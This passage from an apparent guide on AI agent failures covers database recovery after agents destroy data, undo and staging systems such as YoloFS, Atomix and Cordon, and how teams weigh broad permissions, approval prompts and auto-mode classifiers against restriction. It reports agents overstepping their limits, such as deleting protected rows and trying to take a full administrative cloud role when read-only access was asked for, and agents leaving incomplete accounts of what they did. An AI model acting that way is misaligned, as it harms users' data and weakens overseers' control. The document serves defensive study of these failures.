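In a second test, small language models worked as agents on nine databases without backups. Their tasks, such as freeing disk space, invited mistakes. On Cassandra, agents with the default permissions destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials. The team recovered the rows every time because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. It doesn't take one before changing individual rows, so when one agent overwrote rows in further trials with narrower permissions, the loss was permanent.

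ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds, which helped reduce the trials with loss from 68 to 17. But the team started each recovery within seconds of the mistake. The shop took three and a half hours to stop its pricing agent, so a table deleted at 02:14 would have been unrecoverable by then. The other seven databases had no comparable undo in the test, and agents caused permanent loss in 30 to 67 of the 432 trials on each. On a real MySQL server, more data might be recoverable from the change log, because the test setup left the original data out of it.

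In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored next to the original. In 154 of these, the task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list did not include the copy. An agent told to tidy up has no reason to keep such a copy, which is another argument for storing backups in a separate account.

Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the database with an earlier state to find out what to restore. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

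### Undoing the agent's own edits

Many coding agents have an undo function, but it usually covers only some of their changes. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and can restore the files to that point. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints track only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, and they miss most edits by sub-agents. If the agent rewrites the shop's import script with the editor and then deletes a data folder with a shell command, rewinding restores the script but not the folder. Anthropic describes the function as "not a replacement for version control".

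In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how recovery works in 50 agent systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-lived agents and 12 research systems. The review covers eight mechanisms, including checkpoints, rollback, human approval and logs. It found 128 reports of these mechanisms being used in real work, all from the harnesses and runtimes. Of these reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 are unclear.

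The mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the worst results. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. Some sessions resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files by hand, and others came back without their settings. An Aider user who undid a bad edit also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, reverting a session undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents.

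Logs did better, with 7 full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports. A log doesn't restore anything by itself, but people used logs to see what had happened and repair the damage.

These figures are not failure rates, because the only evidence from users for 98 of the 128 reports is GitHub issues. People open issues when something breaks and have little reason to report a rollback that worked. The review also counts one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a function that worked thousands of times in one product can still appear as a single failure. Language models assigned the initial labels, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label against the evidence. The results do show that an undo button can work as designed and still leave damage behind, so a team should test what its own button covers.

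### Holding file changes for review in YoloFS

All three companies whose databases agents deleted in 2025 and 2026 got their data back, but many users do not. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of reports about agents misusing files, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Like GitHub issues in general, these reports are biased towards failure.

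Their filesystem, YoloFS, makes undo easier by keeping an agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to build a program, and one of the packages it uses is malicious:

1. The agent runs the build command inside YoloFS. It sees the normal files, but YoloFS stages every change, meaning that it writes the change to a separate store. The real files stay as they were.
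2. The package tries to read the developer's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. YoloFS pauses the command and asks the developer, who refuses. Staging would not help here, because nobody can reverse a read.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted, along with the blocked read.
4. The agent sees that the build also changed the developer's shell settings. It returns to the previous snapshot and tries another package. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the developer can inspect them later.
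5. At the end, the developer reviews all remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Git offers a similar review, but it does not track files outside the repository or files the developer has configured it to ignore. The ignored files are often sensitive or large.

The team tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the task, as when a deployment script copied the source code to staging and then deleted the original folder. YoloFS had still staged that deletion, so a user could have rejected it, but the team did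 not test whether people notice such deletions when reviewing changes.

Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed a response from the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changed files was short. In a large project, a harmful deletion could be one line in a list of hundreds.

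YoloFS stages only files. If the build script sends an email or deletes a cloud database, the effect is immediate.

### Compensating for outside effects

Suppose 30 customers each bought a ten-pack worth 40 euros for 4 euros. The shop can cancel the orders and refund them, or it can deliver and lose 36 euros on each order, 1,080 euros in total. Either choice offsets the mistake but doesn't undo it, because the customers have already received a confirmation.

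The shop has to find the affected orders before it can compensate anyone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If each order line points to the price entry it used, one query on the 700 wrong entries finds all 30 customers. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer a way to roll anything back.

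Hapuarachchi found no harness or runtime that compensates for effects an agent has already committed in outside systems. Two of the 38, Langflow and Letta, can clean up their own writes when a later step fails. Three research systems have tested compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in production. The shop therefore has to write its own procedure, such as a script that cancels an order, refunds the payment and sends an apology.

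Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can worsen its effects on outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that the rollback can erase the agent's record of an action that has already taken effect, so the agent may repeat the action or be unable to revoke it. Services usually catch repeats by giving each request a unique key. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may write the second request differently, so a key derived from the first request may not match it.

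### Delaying effects until a task is complete

Transactional tool systems reduce the need for compensation by deciding when an effect may become final. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix sorts each tool call into one of three main classes:

- It runs reversible calls at once. The agent reserves the hotel and gets the provider's real confirmation, and Atomix records how to cancel.
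- It buffers changes it can easily postpone, such as writing a local file.
- It holds back irreversible calls. The agent learns that the email is in a queue, but nobody has received it.

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. If every step succeeds and no earlier work on the same resources is still running, it makes the reservations final and sends the email.

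The team compared Atomix with other recovery methods by interrupting tasks in five ways, such as a failed tool or a timeout. Each method had 500 chances to send an email that should not have gone out:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

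Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older techniques sent no invalid emails either, but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer who assigns the classes.

Agents completed far more tasks with Atomix than with most of the other methods, but about as many as with checkpoints. With a 30% chance of a fault at every call, they finished 17 of 30 shop-service tasks cleanly with Atomix (57%) and 16 of 30 with checkpoints (53%), compared with 0 to 7% for the other methods. The main benefit of Atomix over checkpoints is therefore that it holds back irreversible calls. But if a task ends with two such calls and the second fails after the first has gone out, the task is left half done.

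*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a shadow copy and holds every outside action in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks how the steps fit together before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could publish the key. Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows with such risks before any harmful effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover.

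While Cordon holds a hotel reservation in its outbox, the agent has no confirmation number to use in its next step. Atomix provides the number, but the hotel sees a booking that may later be cancelled, possibly for a fee. Once Cordon releases an effect, it can only keep a record for audit and compensation, much like any other system.

Both designs would have needed an extra check to stop the pricing agent. All of its database calls succeeded, so Atomix would not have canceled them. Atomix lets a developer add a check that runs before effects become final, and Cordon can block a task that deletes an unusually large number of files. The shop would have to write a similar check for price cuts.

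### Effects nobody can undo

As Zhong and colleagues put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". For effects like this, the shop can only limit the consequences:

| Effect | What the shop can do instead | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | Cancel it, issue a new one and check the logs for use | Whatever a thief has already copied |
| Leaked customer data | Tell the people affected | The data stays exposed |
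| Wrong email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
| Payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to reclaim it | The money, if the bank fails |
| Deleted data without a backup | Rebuild it from receipts, emails and calendars | Gaps and errors |

Leaked credentials are the easiest damage to repair, because replacing them makes the leaked ones worthless, yet many companies never do it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but testing whether a key still works leaves little room for interpretation.

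Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* explains that replacing a credential often means changing code, deployment pipelines and shared settings. GitGuardian adds that teams fear causing an outage. In a routine replacement, a team can issue the new credential, switch every program to it and then cancel the old one. After a leak, this order gives the thief more time to use the old credential, but cancelling it first stops every program that shares it.

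### Repairing the integration

A restored agent still has the instructions, tools and permissions that led to the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 35 runs, returning the agents to their state just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A language model made these judgments, so the exact split is uncertain.

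The shop first replaces every secret the agent could have exposed, not only the agent's own token, and gives the agent a new token that can only change prices. A rule could then, for example, limit the agent to 100 price changes a night and require approval for any cut of more than half. This would have blocked the pricing fault, which cut the price of a ten-pack by 90%. But if the supplier next changes from packs of ten to packs of eight, the price would fall by only 20% and the change would pass. The rule therefore also has to reject any price change where the pack size on the supplier's list differs from the one in the database.

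Sometimes the service provider has to make the repair. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) changed its API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its dashboard already did. This gives every customer time to notice a mistake, but each customer still has to find and replace tokens that permit too much.

Next, the shop replays the incident as a test. Kaya and colleagues used this method to check recovery on ClickHouse and Cassandra. They reset the database, repeated the agent's successful commands in order under the same accounts, compared the damage with the original record and then ran the recovery. The damage matched in 193 of 194 replays. The shop could do the same in staging:

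1. Load a copy of the database from before the fault, with invented customer data, and connect stand-ins for the mail and payment services so that the test cannot contact anyone.
2. Send the recorded calls through the new rule. It should refuse all 700 wrong changes and accept the ordinary price changes from other nights.
3. Run the agent itself on the supplier's list several times. The recorded calls test only the rule, and a model may make different calls each time.
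4. Switch the rule off, let the damage happen, and time how long staff need to restore the prices and find the affected orders.

The fourth step is to test the recovery. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested rollback procedure that covers the agent's earlier configuration, tool versions and any lasting memory. If the pricing agent had saved a note that this supplier quotes prices per pack, restoring the database would leave the note in place, and the agent could repeat the mistake. The paper also advises identifying irreversible actions before enabling a change, so that stricter controls can apply to them.

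The shop should keep the test and run it again whenever someone changes the agent's model, tools or permissions.

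## How teams weigh delivery speed against restriction

The shop's staff spent time narrowing the pricing agent's permissions and testing the repair. They could have set up an administrator's token in a few minutes, and on most nights the agent would have done the same work with it.

### Why broad access is the quick choice

Before work starts, a team often can't list what access an agent will need. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a coding assistant may only have to read code for one request, then write it for the next, then use another repository for the third. If its token covers only the first request, the assistant will fail at the second, but covering all three gives it too much access during each.

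Every refusal also holds up work until someone deals with it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who used to list approved commands by hand, and the system would still reject combinations of them. A developer who ends such interruptions with one broad permission rule benefits the same day, while the harm the rule makes possible may never occur.

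Harm from a faulty integration may fall on people other than the team that built it. The PocketOS deletion left rental companies without their bookings, and customers had to replace secrets after the Salesloft theft. Within one company, a product team can meet its deadline and leave the operations team to restore the data.

Agents can also choose overly broad access when they set up permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it.

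### How common excess permissions are

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show that least privilege is rare in practice. One is that 99.8% of GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs such as running tests, had too many privileges. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) reported this figure after analyzing 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. It counts the 99.8% as over-privileged because they had read-write access. A share so close to 100% probably reflects a default setting that hardly anyone changed.

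The other figure is that identities in one vendor's data used only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues take it from a March 2023 post by Joy Chik on Microsoft's security blog, which reported findings from that year's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the problem, since the post also announced new features of Entra, Microsoft's identity product. An unused permission may also still be necessary, since an account for restoring backups may need its main permission only once in three years.

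Both figures predate today's agents. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 coding-agent setups published on GitHub. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings approved in advance either all shell commands or broad use of a program that can run other code. In 101 (3.8%), a skill (a reusable package of instructions) came with similarly broad approval. Three setups had both, so 165 (6.2%) had at least one.

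Developers' own settings appear to be much looser. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. These two figures may cover all users or only those with a rule, so the share of users with such broad rules could be from 24% to 48%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

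The two counts differ partly because a published setup may omit the rules a developer keeps on a laptop. Neither count measures how many of these agents run in a sandbox, where a broad rule can do less damage.

### Approval fatigue

Many products ask a person to approve each risky action, so that the agent can have broad access without using it unsupervised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company put the share at 97%.

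Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to permission prompts. The testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of their own code or data was at risk, so developers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that did better in this study.

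For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

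Rules written in advance reduce the number of prompts, but they help only if they determine whether an action may proceed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

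Participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who approved each action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They also did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

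### Whether a firm boundary speeds up work

If people approve almost everything, a team could instead set a firm boundary and let the agent work freely inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. This suggests that fewer steps need a person, but Anthropic did not report whether anyone finished their work sooner.

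In an independent comparison, Zhong and colleagues also ran their 112 routine file tasks on other coding agents, with a test program approving every request.

| Agent | User responses per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.4 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Copilot CLI | 1.3 | 1.1 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 | 2.9 | 75% |

Codex ran commands in a sandbox and asked for approval only when one had to run outside it. It needed less than half as many responses from the user as Claude Code, though it often had to run a command twice. Gemini CLI's stricter policy blocked most paths outside the project, so the agent kept retrying, asked for approval more often and completed fewer tasks. A boundary therefore saves time only if it allows the access the tasks require. The agents also used different models, which may explain part of the differences.

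Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. The company's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model's judgement. Reading files and editing inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so neither can influence its decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass re-examines them.

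In Anthropic's March tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second pass cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, or about 9 of the 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

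In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode themselves and may base that choice on the task.

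A separate prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs adds little evidence that auto mode helps. None of 720 attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The gain in finished work could be smaller, because developers who already produce more may be quicker to adopt auto mode, and a pull request still has to pass review.

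Auto mode reduces interruptions, but it relies on judgement that can go either way, so it doesn't test the claim about firm boundaries. A sandbox that blocks a folder does so however the user phrases the request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's own argument for setting fixed limits on files, network and execution rather than relying only on prompts or safeguards in the model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

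### Restricting first and widening on evidence

Government agencies favour starting with narrow access. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says the guidance recommends deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies also warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

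The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until standards and security tools improve, according to Information Security Buzz. After several incidents with AI models, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August that calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance was still in development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

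This approach makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. A team that discovers a permission was too broad only after a customer list leaks can't reverse the leak. Narrow access also protects sensitive data, provided the team counts reading as a risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it also processes outside text and can send messages.

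Teams also need the right kind of evidence before widening an agent's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose that if an agent has temporarily received the same right for many recent tasks, the system should suggest that the owner make it permanent. They also propose considering rights for removal when nobody has used them for some time. They stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs a right, not that permanent access is safe. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn about products that learn from past approvals, because someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may be doing so out of fatigue.

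After the SaaStr deletion, Replit restricted its agent to a development database by default. Users did not have to write a rule or answer more prompts. The main drawback is an extra step when a change is ready for production.

### Starting broad and relying on undo

Others argue that nobody can write a good policy in advance, so an agent should be free to act as long as people can see and reverse the results. Zhong and colleagues conclude this from the failures of fixed policies in their 290 reports, and their filesystem, YoloFS, puts it into practice.

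This approach works well when every effect is a change to a file, because a wrong edit wastes only a few minutes. It works badly for sensitive data, which is why even YoloFS requires approval before an agent reads a private key. The approach is riskier when the agent reads outside text, because an attacker who takes over the agent through that text gets all of its broad access at once and needs only seconds to use it.

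Monitoring also works only if someone can tell a harmful action from a permitted one. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, but an alarm for forbidden actions would not have gone off because the agent never exceeded its permissions.

The 48-hour recovery window that Railway added to its API after the PocketOS deletion follows this approach, but it does not help if a token is leaked or a database is copied.

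The companies Vorwerck describes give agents broad access for some types of action and narrow access for others. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run overnight with automated approval, but engineers forbid the most dangerous commands. One engineer also checks every code review Claude writes before it goes to a colleague. At Gusto, a business software company, an engineer goes back to checking each call by hand when working on Terraform or AWS. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. All three companies keep people in charge of some actions that are hard to undo, but Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, so they are not a representative sample.

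### Accepting a less general agent

A team can also choose to use the agent for fewer tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC as saying that agents are likely to help most with tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". A team can list in advance the permissions such tasks need, which removes the main reason for granting broad ones.

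Restricting an agent from the start is the best choice when it needs both sensitive data and text from strangers. Undoing the agent's actions cannot recover leaked data, and gradually widening its access would eventually combine the permissions an attack needs. In a shop, for example, a model that reads emails but can only choose responses from a fixed list can still handle routine cases, though customers with unusual ones wait longer.

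The same restriction makes little sense for an agent that drafts changes to an internal style guide, because it handles no secrets, reads nothing from outside, and makes only edits that are easy to reverse. Several narrow agents also take more upkeep than one general agent, and the company still has to check what they could do in combination.

### A release plan for refunds

The shop's support agent combines outside text, private data and payments, so it should start with narrow access. The shop could release it in three steps, with conditions to meet before each one:

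| Step | What the agent may do | What the shop requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Read the order in the case and recommend a refund to an employee | A test from the agent's own environment fails to reach other orders or the payment service |
| Proposed changes | Prepare a refund that a clerk approves or rejects | In 100 cases, staff have compared its recommendations with decisions that employees made without seeing them, and have fixed the cause of any serious error |
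| Limited writes | Pay refunds of up to 100 euros itself, at most 20 a day | 300 proposals in a row without an error, a successful drill in revoking the token, and a separate model without tools to read the emails |

In the first step, the agent's recommendation appears as plain text on the employee's screen, because loading an image could send customer data to an attacker.

In the second step, another employee should compare each proposal with the warehouse's records, because a clerk may approve a proposal that is wrong. The shop also plants some wrong refunds among the real proposals, with payment disabled, to find out how many the clerks catch.

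The number 300 comes from a simple calculation. If the agent proposed a wrong refund in 1% of cases and its errors were independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

After 300 correct proposals, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% for cases like these. At 20 refunds a day, this takes 15 working days. If a clerk needs one minute per refund and costs 30 euros an hour, the approvals cost 150 euros, plus the time for the second check. For a team that wants to ship, the three-week delay probably matters more than the expense.

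The limit of 100 euros follows from comparing the cost of an approval with the loss it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, *q* the share of wrong refunds that clerks catch, *L* the loss from a wrong refund and *c* the cost of one approval. Approval pays for itself if

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose *p* is 1%, clerks catch half of the planted errors and each approval costs 50 cents. Approval is then worthwhile for losses above 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 100 euros. If the clerks caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about 370 euros. The shop should then improve the review, for example by showing the warehouse record next to the amount, before it lets the agent pay larger refunds alone.

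Both calculations cover only ordinary mistakes. An attacker who finds a request that works will repeat it, so results from 300 honest customers can't predict what a hostile one will do. The third step therefore requires a separate model to read the emails, and the daily limit has to stay.

The agent returns to the second step whenever the shop changes the agent's model or tools, because the 300 cases tested the old version. Correct refunds are also no evidence that the agent will perform other actions correctly. If someone later wants it to change customers' bank details, that permission needs its own plan, starting again with read-only access.
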